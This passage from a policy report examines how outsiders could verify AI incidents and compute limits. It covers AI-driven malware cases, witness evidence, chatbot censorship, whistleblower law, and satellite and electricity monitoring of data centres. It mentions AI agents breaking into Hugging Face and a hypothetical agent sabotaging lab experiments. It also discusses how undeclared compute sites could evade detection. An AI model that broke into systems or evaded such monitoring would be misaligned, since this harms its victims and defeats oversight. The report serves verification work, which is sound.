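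The research couldn't show which industry was responsible. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas. It adds that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. The government then cracked down more widely, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Outsiders could check whether this worked, because the stations kept measuring. These estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year, come from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), by the US agency that runs one of the two global networks:

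| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure includes 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Emissions of two related chemicals, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other a common by-product of making it, rose and fell much as CFC-11 emissions did. This is good evidence that factories had been producing new CFC-11 and that many of them stopped. It's less clear how much the scientists who exposed the production contributed to its decline. Production in eastern China seems to have begun falling in 2017 or 2018, and Montzka and colleagues published in May 2018, so some of the decline may have preceded their paper.

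Eastern China accounted for only about 60% (±30 percentage points) of the fall in global emissions. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no station close enough. The monitoring was also slow, and the public didn't learn of the new emissions until about five years after they began. The measurements also don't show that the Chinese government lied, since factories in Shandong may have hidden their production from it too.

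### What an AI incident would leave abroad

An AI incident can leave traces on foreign computers, although it releases nothing into the air. An AI system that attacks targets abroad sends them network traffic and may leave malicious code on their machines. If it breaks a service that foreigners use, they will notice the outage, and if it trades erratically on an international exchange, the effects will be visible in the prices.

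In several recent cases, people outside the responsible organization noticed AI-driven activity first. In the Hugging Face breach, as with Chernobyl, outsiders detected the event and an admission established who was responsible.

Without an admission, even a complete copy of the code may not identify the attacker. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug in emails to Ukrainian officials. The program sent written requests to an AI model, which returned commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. Investigators could read the requests in the code and see that they went through Hugging Face to a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence,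 so the model's country of origin did not indicate the attacker's.

A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment). Researchers at New York University then said it was a prototype from their study. ESET had found real code and understood what it did, but nobody had used it in an attack. If researchers in a military laboratory had written it, they might not have come forward, and the false alarm could have lasted much longer.

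The company that runs a model can sometimes see an attack that the victims miss. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its Claude model against about 30 organizations around the world, and it later attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could see the activity because the hackers' instructions passed through its systems. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and the victims might have noticed only an ordinary break-in.

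Investigators can't trace network traffic to its source as reliably as they can trace material carried by wind. Nobody at Mayak could control where the wind carried the ruthenium, but hackers can route an attack through rented or hijacked computers in several countries. The victim sees only the last of these computers, so investigators need records from the operator of each one, and some operators will have deleted them or will refuse to help. Hackers can also imitate another group's code. A government accused on this kind of evidence can therefore deny responsibility more plausibly than Russia could for the ruthenium.

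Market disturbances are easy to detect but can be hard to explain. The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, was visible worldwide in trading data. But it took US prosecutors until 2015 to charge a trader based in London, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed. The authorities had legal access to the exchanges' records, whereas outsiders investigating an AI trading system in an uncooperative country would have much less evidence.

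Most outages, like most detections of radioactive iodine in Norway, have ordinary causes. As a hypothetical example, suppose foreign monitors see 1,000 serious outages in a country each year, and AI failures cause five of them. A test that correctly flags 90% of the AI failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other outages would flag about 24 in total, of which AI failures would have caused fewer than five. Investigators could use the flags to decide where to look, but an accusation based on one of them would probably be wrong.

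Keeping more records would help. Hopp and colleagues could analyse the ruthenium long after the event because the Vienna station's filters still existed, including some from before and after the release for comparison. Internet companies could also preserve traffic records and samples of suspicious code, and share them through an informal group like the Ring of Five. Unlike air filters, traffic records contain private information, so companies would have to limit what they kept and who could see it.

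These methods work only for incidents whose effects reach people outside the country. If a release as large as the one in 2017 happened in Europe today, the monitoring networks would almost certainly detect it, so the lack of a detection is good evidence that none has occurred. Foreign networks offer no such assurance about AI, because an agent that sabotages experiments inside its own laboratory, or a military system that picks the wrong targets on a closed network, may leave no trace outside the country. Outsiders would then have to learn about the incident from someone who was there.

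## Witnesses, leaks and censorship

On 3 April 2003 China's health minister, Zhang Wenkang, announced that Beijing had had 12 cases of SARS and three deaths, and that the disease was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon at a military hospital in the city, knew this was wrong because colleagues had told him that another military hospital, No. 309, had about 60 SARS patients and that seven had died. He wrote to two television stations, but neither broadcast his letter. A copy reached *Time* magazine, which published his account on 8 April.

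Nobody abroad could have discovered this with instruments. Roughly 200 people die in Beijing on an ordinary day, so seven more over several weeks would not have stood out in a count of excess deaths. But Jiang's letter was easy to check, because he signed it and named the hospital. A WHO team already in Beijing asked to see the military hospitals. *Time* later reported that staff hid patients before the visits, moving some to a hotel and driving others around the city in ambulances. Even so, the team said on 16 April that Beijing probably had 100 to 200 cases, while the official count was 37. Four days later the government raised its count to 339, with another 402 suspected, and dismissed Zhang and the city's mayor. By the end of the epidemic Beijing had recorded about 2,500 cases.

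New infections can't explain a ninefold rise within days. The vice-minister who announced the new total blamed poor communication among Beijing's hospitals, some of which belonged to the army and didn't report to the city. This explanation is partly plausible, and Zhang may not have known the true number on 3 April, but it doesn't account for the patients who were put in ambulances to hide them.

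The army detained Jiang for about seven weeks in 2004, after he asked China's leaders to reassess the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat sold on the black market. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. Such a leak would have meant that Moscow was breaking the treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors.

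Some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the CIA on the case. Anthrax was common among livestock in the Urals, and people can catch it by eating infected meat. New cases appeared for about six weeks, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores but could be explained by people continuing to buy or store infected meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with a detailed account of the outbreak, including evidence of damage to the victims' intestines. Meselson also believed that American accusations had been wrong before. The US government had said that communist forces in Southeast Asia were spraying a toxic "yellow rain", and he and others had argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

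The question stayed open until the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said the military had caused the outbreak, and Russia let Meselson's team into the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. These showed severe damage to the lymph nodes in the chest, as expected in people who had inhaled spores. The infection had reached the intestines through the blood.

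The team also had an official list of the dead. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, led interviews with survivors and bereaved families to find out where each victim had been during the day. When the researchers mapped these places, most fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Further along the same line, sheep and cows had died in villages up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Several victims were army reservists whose training inside the strip had begun that day. If infected meat had been the cause, the cases would have clustered by shop and household instead of along the path of the wind.

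Meselson and colleagues published this analysis in *Science* in 1994, under the title *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*. It also explained why new cases had kept appearing for six weeks, since some people fell ill as late as 43 days after breathing in the spores. The researchers estimated that less than a gram had escaped, far too little for a foreign air filter to detect.

The map didn't show why the spores escaped. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet bioweapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that a technician had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started work without replacing it. He had heard this from colleagues and dated it to the last Friday in March, three days before the wind blew in the right direction. His account of the filter could still be correct, but nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm it.

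### A Chinese ship and an American chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an error by an AI chatbot. The public found out in September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four unnamed sources.

An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, the analyst then used AI again to turn this into a formal report, which circulated widely in the military. The report looked like any other, so commanders had no obvious reason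 to doubt it. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the ship sailed on.

Some details have less support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text at length, so readers can count the sources for each claim. Two people said that armed troops were preparing to board. One of those two and a third person said that military planes were in the air. Only one person said that the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about what China would have done. CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Dozens of news outlets repeated the story, but they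 all relied on CNN, so they don't add any confirmation.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately reply to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports "as a matter of policy". The department gives the same answer to true and false stories, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from it. CNN's account is still fairly credible because four people gave CNN a consistent and specific story. But this evidence is much weaker than the evidence on Sverdlovsk, where researchers could examine tissue and visit the graves.

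The Chinese government may not have known about the episode either. Two days after CNN's report, the state-run *Global Times* published *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). The article took its facts from CNN and quoted Chinese analysts but no Chinese official. One analyst, Shen Yi of Fudan University, said the two countries could set up ways to manage such crises without sharing military models or sensitive data. An incident channel would not require sharing those, but Washington would still have had to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake.

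Similar errors have probably happened before. CNN's sources said so, but nobody has described the earlier cases in public. The sources also said that the US military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets.

### Promises that a human decides

Humans took part at every stage of the ship episode. An analyst put the question to the chatbot and sent the report, and commanders ordered the interception. Humans also caught the error, but a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would not have prevented the episode.

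The United States and China appear to have promised in November 2026 to keep humans involved in decisions, but it is unclear which decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said humans should "always" be involved, AsiaOne reported. Udinmwen described a narrower promise that covered only "major" military decisions. No written statement released after the talks contains either version. By contrast, the White House put it in writing when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

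A satellite photo of a missile launcher can't show who approved the target or how carefully that person reviewed it. The US military says commanders always make the final decision, but GZERO Media (2026), summarizing the work of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, gives reason to question how much scrutiny that involves. The military's main AI platform, Maven, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and can now process 5,000. Manson thinks the military is losing its ability to cross-check them. If 20 officers, a number chosen only for illustration, split 5,000 targets among them and each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have less than three minutes per target. Maven may seldom run at full capacity, however. One of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent the deaths of civilians or friendly troops.

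An American strike on a school in Iran shows how hard it is to find out afterwards whether AI was to blame. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which didn't show that a school was there. According to Military Times, investigators wanted to know whether a human had verified the target, and they were still waiting for an official explanation. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead of software. They may well be right. Former military leaders told Semafor that planners would have chosen a fixed site like this one in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But someone who had promoted military AI would also have a reason to blame people, and readers can't check the motives of unnamed sources. Lyngaas's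 *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that members of Congress have had trouble getting answers too.

Insiders could say how long officers spend on each target and how often they reject one. The rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself, because officers who approve 99% of targets may have accurate software or may not be checking the targets. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into their X-ray scans. An army could similarly insert false targets and record how many its officers catch, but outsiders would need an insider to confirm that the results were real.

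### What censors give away

When censors suppress a subject, outsiders learn that somebody considers it sensitive. In August 2025, police in Jiangyou, Sichuan province, beat people protesting about the official response to a teenage bullying case. Videos quickly disappeared from social media, and by 5 August the microblogging site Weibo was blocking searches about the incident. Alex Colville of the China Media Project then asked several Chinese chatbots about the Jiangyou police.

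Zhipu's and Moonshot's models refused immediately. DeepSeek's began to write about the protests, but then the answer vanished, presumably because a separate filter had blocked it. When Colville asked Baidu's chatbot about police beating people in Jiangyou, a reply appeared all at once, as if someone had written it beforehand. It described the claim as inaccurate "because police are law enforcement officers who maintain social order".

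Chinese rules require a company that registers a model to supply a list of at least 10,000 unsafe keywords and to update it at least weekly once the model is online. A new refusal can therefore show roughly when a subject became sensitive. Outsiders who wanted to look for signs of AI accidents this way would have to ask a chatbot the same questions regularly, since a refusal is weak evidence unless the chatbot answered the week before. A downloaded copy of the model wouldn't help with recent events, because its training data predates them and its developer can't update its filters.

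The companies' chatbots also differ in what they will discuss. ByteDance's chatbot gave information about the bullying and suggested changing the subject. DeepSeek refused to discuss a 2023 trial of two human rights activists that Baidu's chatbot described in detail. Moonshot's model answered a question about a driver who ran into a crowd outside a primary school, using articles that had since disappeared from the messaging app WeChat. Simultaneous refusals by several chatbots are therefore better evidence of an official instruction than a refusal by one, which could come from a single cautious company.

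Censorship can give an early signal. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the Chinese live-streaming app YY began blocking 45 terms related to the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019. That was nearly three weeks before China acknowledged that the virus could spread between people. However, no one could have learned from the terms how the virus spread, and the Citizen Lab didn't publish them until March 2020.

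Censors also suppress stories for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). They found that censors concentrated on events that might bring people onto the streets, deleting posts about them whether the posts supported or attacked the government, but left a lot of harsh criticism online. If that still holds, a minor robotaxi crash that draws an angry crowd would attract more censorship than a dangerous laboratory failure that nobody has heard of.

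Suppose that 30 of every 100 rumours about AI accidents are true, and that censors delete 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. They would delete 24 true rumours and 28 false ones, so 46% of the deleted rumours would be true. They would leave 6 true rumours and 42 false ones, so 12.5% of the rumours still online would be true. With these invented numbers, deletion makes a rumour more credible, but a deleted rumour is still more likely to be false than true.

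American military secrecy leaves fewer traces of this kind. The government didn't have to delete anything about the Chinese ship, because the information was secret from the start.

### Why witnesses can be wrong

Witnesses can be right about the cause of an incident and badly wrong about its scale. Early reports in the Russian émigré press correctly blamed the military for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but put the death toll as high as a thousand, about 15 times the number researchers later confirmed.

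Other witnesses invent their central claim. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany, said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States presented his claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003, shortly before it invaded Iraq. Nobody found the laboratories, and in 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. His story appealed to officials who already believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, as a story about a hidden Chinese AI disaster would appeal to some in Washington now.

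Governments also plant stories. In 1983 an Indian newspaper with Soviet backing printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, claiming that the US military had created the AIDS virus. The letter was part of a KGB campaign, and Soviet media later spread the story around the world. An anonymous letter about a rogue AI in a military laboratory would be just as easy to write today, and a chatbot could supply convincing technical details.

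People who reveal something by accident have less opportunity to shape it. *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* (Lyngaas, CNN) reports that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT almost as a diary of a covert campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad. In one episode, operators allegedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident living in America. The official probably didn't expect outsiders to read these notes, so they are unlikely to have been planted. But the official may have exaggerated, as people do when describing their own work, and the public knows about the notes only through OpenAI, which chose what to publish.

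Witnesses can best protect against all these errors by pointing to something others can examine. Jiang named a hospital, and Abramova and Grinberg kept tissue. An AI engineer could keep dated logs or tell inspectors which server to look at. But such details also help a government identify the witness, because perhaps only five people had access to that log. A journalist who removes these details to protect the source leaves readers with little more than the source's word.

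### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

China encourages some insiders to report wrongdoing, but only to the state. In 2019 its State Council, or cabinet, called for rewards and strict protection for whistleblowers who reveal serious violations or major hidden risks. An engineer who told a regulator about a concealed AI accident might benefit from this guidance, but it helps little if the regulator also wants to conceal the accident. Giving state secrets to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison. Especially serious cases carry ten years to life, and courts can impose the death penalty if the harm to the state is particularly grave. The government decides what counts as secret, and a 2024 revision of the secrecy law extended controls to "work secrets", a vague category of official information that falls short of a state secret.

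In the United States, legal protection for AI workers who report risks depends on where they work and whom they tell. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a responsible manager, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on more general laws. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. A Senate bill introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide. Companies have also had ways to keep former staff quiet. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticized the company.

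Members of the US armed forces can legally take a complaint to Congress or an inspector general. The law doesn't protect them if they give classified information to a reporter, so CNN's sources for the ship story may have risked prosecution.

The European Union has the broadest whistleblower rules on paper. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, and an employer who punishes one of them has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. People can go to the press if the authorities fail to act or if the danger to the public is imminent. But the AI Act doesn't apply to military systems, and the directive leaves classified information to national law. Neither would protect an officer in a European army who reported that soldiers were approving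 a machine's targets without looking at them.

None of these laws clearly protects someone who reports to a foreign inspector. If governments want insiders to help check an AI agreement, they will have to make those reports legal at home.

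## Satellite and electricity data on AI data centres

Outsiders can photograph a large AI data centre without the host country's permission, and nobody inside has to risk prison to provide information. When a state uses its own satellites and sensors this way, arms controllers call them national technical means. Private researchers now do similar work with commercial satellite images. A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers, and the largest ones built for AI can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Their cooling and power equipment is a proxy indicator for compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, but it doesn't show what a site is running, whether the model is safe, or whether anything has gone wrong.

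### How analysts find a site

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a directory of AI data centres, usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or other databases, according to its *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

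A data centre looks much like a warehouse from above, but the equipment around it distinguishes it. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units usually sit outside, as rows of boxes or towers with fans on top. Backup diesel generators line the walls, and a substation connects the site to the grid. In China, the substation is often inside a building, so analysts look for the cables coming out of that building.

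Free European satellite images, with pixels ten metres wide, can show land clearing and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires pixels about 30 centimetres wide. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a newspaper could afford to check a single site.

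Pictures taken over time show when each stage of construction happened and can expose false claims about it. On 21 April 2025 the builder Khazna said that the "steel structures" of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and part of the main building still had no steel in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. Analysts could check a government's claims about construction in the same way, including exaggerated claims of progress.

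### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw, which Epoch calls IT power. The calculation then continues to chips and compute:

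IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

compute = number of chips × speed of each chip

The cooling overhead is slightly more than one, because lights and power supplies also give off heat. Epoch expresses compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

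One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model used these figures to estimate 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

Epoch normally assumes an overhead of at most 1.2 for Google, so 210.5 MW of cooling should support at least 175 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each of the three finished buildings, or 237 MW in total, and does not explain the difference. Google may have installed much more cooling than it needs, or Epoch may have put more weight on other evidence, since it also used regulatory filings.

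Epoch thinks about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that means a range of roughly 170 to 330 MW. At OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, six sources and calculations gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building. The predictions of Epoch's cooling model were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison. However, Epoch had adjusted the model to fit those figures, so it may do worse on new sites.

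The method can also fail badly if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW for a building far too small to use that much. The model doesn't cover some designs, including Amazon's standard building.

### Why compute is harder to estimate than power

Epoch lists the same IT power for every building at Omaha but very different amounts of compute:

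| Building | Start of operation | IT power | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The difference comes from the chips, because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Epoch assumes that Google fills each building with the chips it was buying shortly before the building opened, but nobody can see the chips from above. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with the latest ones, the site's compute could rise severalfold without any visible change to the roof or the cooling towers.

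Two Chinese data centres with nearly the same power capacity have very different estimated computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes one in Hebei province with 169 MW and only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch thinks it uses Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with American export rules. If Epoch is wrong about the chips at either site, its estimate of computing power there could be off by a factor of two or more.

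On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity at a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, according to Epoch's *AI data centers updates*.

A building may also be partly empty. Tom's Hardware argues that China can build a 1,000 MW data centre much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Epoch assumes that 76% of the racks in one future building at Horinger will be in use. This is a reported figure for the surrounding district, and satellites can't confirm it.

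The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a data centre has, what type they are or how much power they use. They seem to have been right about the number and type of chips, but their doubts about power now look too pessimistic, at least for large sites where analysts can identify the cooling equipment and check their estimates against other documents.

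### How much the directory covers, and how much of China

Epoch AI started its directory of data centres in November 2025 with 13 sites, all American, which it said held about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gave the same share in July 2026. Coverage reached 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% by 3 December. The 90% confidence interval for the December figure is wide, at 30% to 79%, partly because the world total is itself an estimate based on chip sales.

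The remaining compute may be unlocated only because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency with more staff and better satellites would presumably find more. But even the top of Epoch's interval leaves a fifth of the world's compute unlocated, far too much to rule out undeclared data centres.

Coverage of China is much thinner. Only three of the 86 sites in the September directory were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch's data. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against taking it as evidence of where companies are building. By November the directory included at least five operating Chinese sites, which together had about 340,000 H100-equivalents, a third as much as OpenAI's site in Abilene. That could be most of China's AI compute or a small part of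 it, depending on how many chips the country has, which satellite images can't show.

Permits are one reason for the difference. Epoch could read a draft air-quality permit with details of the cooling towers for Omaha, but for Zhangbei it relied on satellite pictures, its cooling model and what it knows about chips. Some Chinese plans become public because local governments and companies like to advertise large investments. Epoch learned from a local government notice that one Horinger building had passed a completion check in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, Bloomberg found in 2025 that Chinese companies were planning 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, and that local authorities had authorized them. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider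 and the non-profit SCSP, also maps AI data centres across the country.

Beijing could order local governments and companies to stop publishing such details. Epoch AI would then have more trouble learning about new sites, their owners and their chips, though it could still count cooling towers at the sites it already knew. Epoch also removes the names of Chinese sites from its separate database of AI computing clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so readers can't check those entries.

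### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre of that size could fit into about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or very large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. Smaller data centres are harder to identify because they can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and there are far more of them. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

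The 10 MW limit comes mostly from one small test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centres in satellite pictures. It recognized every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 MW, and the sample had none between that and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

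Whether satellites' 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on what an agreement prohibits. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. Completing a run that large within two years would take about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 MW, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. If the chips were all in one building, it would use three times the minimum power that satellites can reliably detect. Another proposal would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that about 20 chips could reach in two years at the same rate, which is too few for satellites to detect. Developers are also learning to train equally capable models with less compute, so an agreement would have to lower its limits over time to keep covering models of the same capability.

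*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concluded that underwater sites are a relatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, but that the risk isn't zero.

### What electricity meters can find

Power companies could find much smaller sites than satellites can. A developer could divide a training run among many small sites, so Parshall examined whether a power company could detect a group of 16 H100 chips. That is about the largest group that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would leave unregistered.

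In use, 16 of these chips and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts. Parshall adds 60% for cooling, which brings the total to about 26 kilowatts. The average American home draws 1.2 kilowatts, so a house with these chips would use more than 20 times as much electricity.

Businesses are harder to check, because about 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. But most businesses use much less electricity at night, while AI training runs around the clock. Parshall therefore also looks at the load factor:

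load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A typical business has a load factor (average power use divided by peak use) of about 0.5, while a site that trains AI day and night would be close to 1. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, investigators would have about 7,000 to check. A simulation meant to represent the whole country implies fewer than 20. Neither number is firm, because the measured buildings weren't a representative sample, but both are small enough to be manageable. Nearly all the flagged buildings would be false alarms, such as cold stores and telephone exchanges.

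Power companies have already done similar work. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. BC Hydro, the province's power company, compared the electricity flowing into each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, to find where some was missing. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

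Even with full access to the data, the method doesn't cover sites that generate their own power, and it works much less well against operators who disguise their use. Parshall estimates that finding these operators would take physical inspections, in many scenarios about as many as the roughly 30,000 that American workplace safety inspectors make each year.

The larger problem for outsiders is that the host country holds the data. The state owns China's main grid companies, and an opaque government could refuse to share their records or alter them before sharing them. Altering them convincingly would take some work, since the electricity entering a district has to match what its customers use, but a government that controls the meters for both could do it.

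Grid monitoring is therefore most useful to a government that wants to know what is happening in its own territory. Monitoring could still make that government's assurances more reliable, because a ministry could check a province's reports against local electricity records.

### Would a shutdown be visible?

Epoch looks for signs in satellite images that a building is running. Satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear in the image. Epoch concluded from these smears that three buildings at Horinger were operating. In March 2026, water vapour was visible over some of the first building's cooling towers, but not over another building, where a crane was still in place. At Zhangbei, snow in the fan openings of some chillers suggested that they were off, since warm air from a working chiller would have melted it.

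Satellite pictures might show that a company had shut down a large data centre after an accident, but only if they were taken at the right time. By November 2026, Epoch's entry for Horinger listed seven detailed pictures taken over several years, and its entry for Zhangbei listed two, the latest from December 2025. A week-long shutdown between pictures would not show up. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that satellite pictures are better for following construction than for monitoring ongoing activity. A government with its own satellites could take pictures more often. Thermal cameras can also show whether a building is giving off heat, but Epoch gets its thermal pictures from drones, which a hostile government could keep out of its airspace.

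Most stoppages have ordinary causes. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to figures that Teague and colleagues cite. Power cuts, repairs and chip installation can stop a building for longer. Some idle equipment is normal too, because AI data centres typically average only 60% to 80% of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI.

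Many AI incidents wouldn't stop a data centre's cooling fans. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the data centre running them presumably looked the same in satellite images as on any other day. Satellite images also don't show whose models are running. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia, the largest of the five Chinese sites, and labels its suggestion that ByteDance uses the site "speculative".

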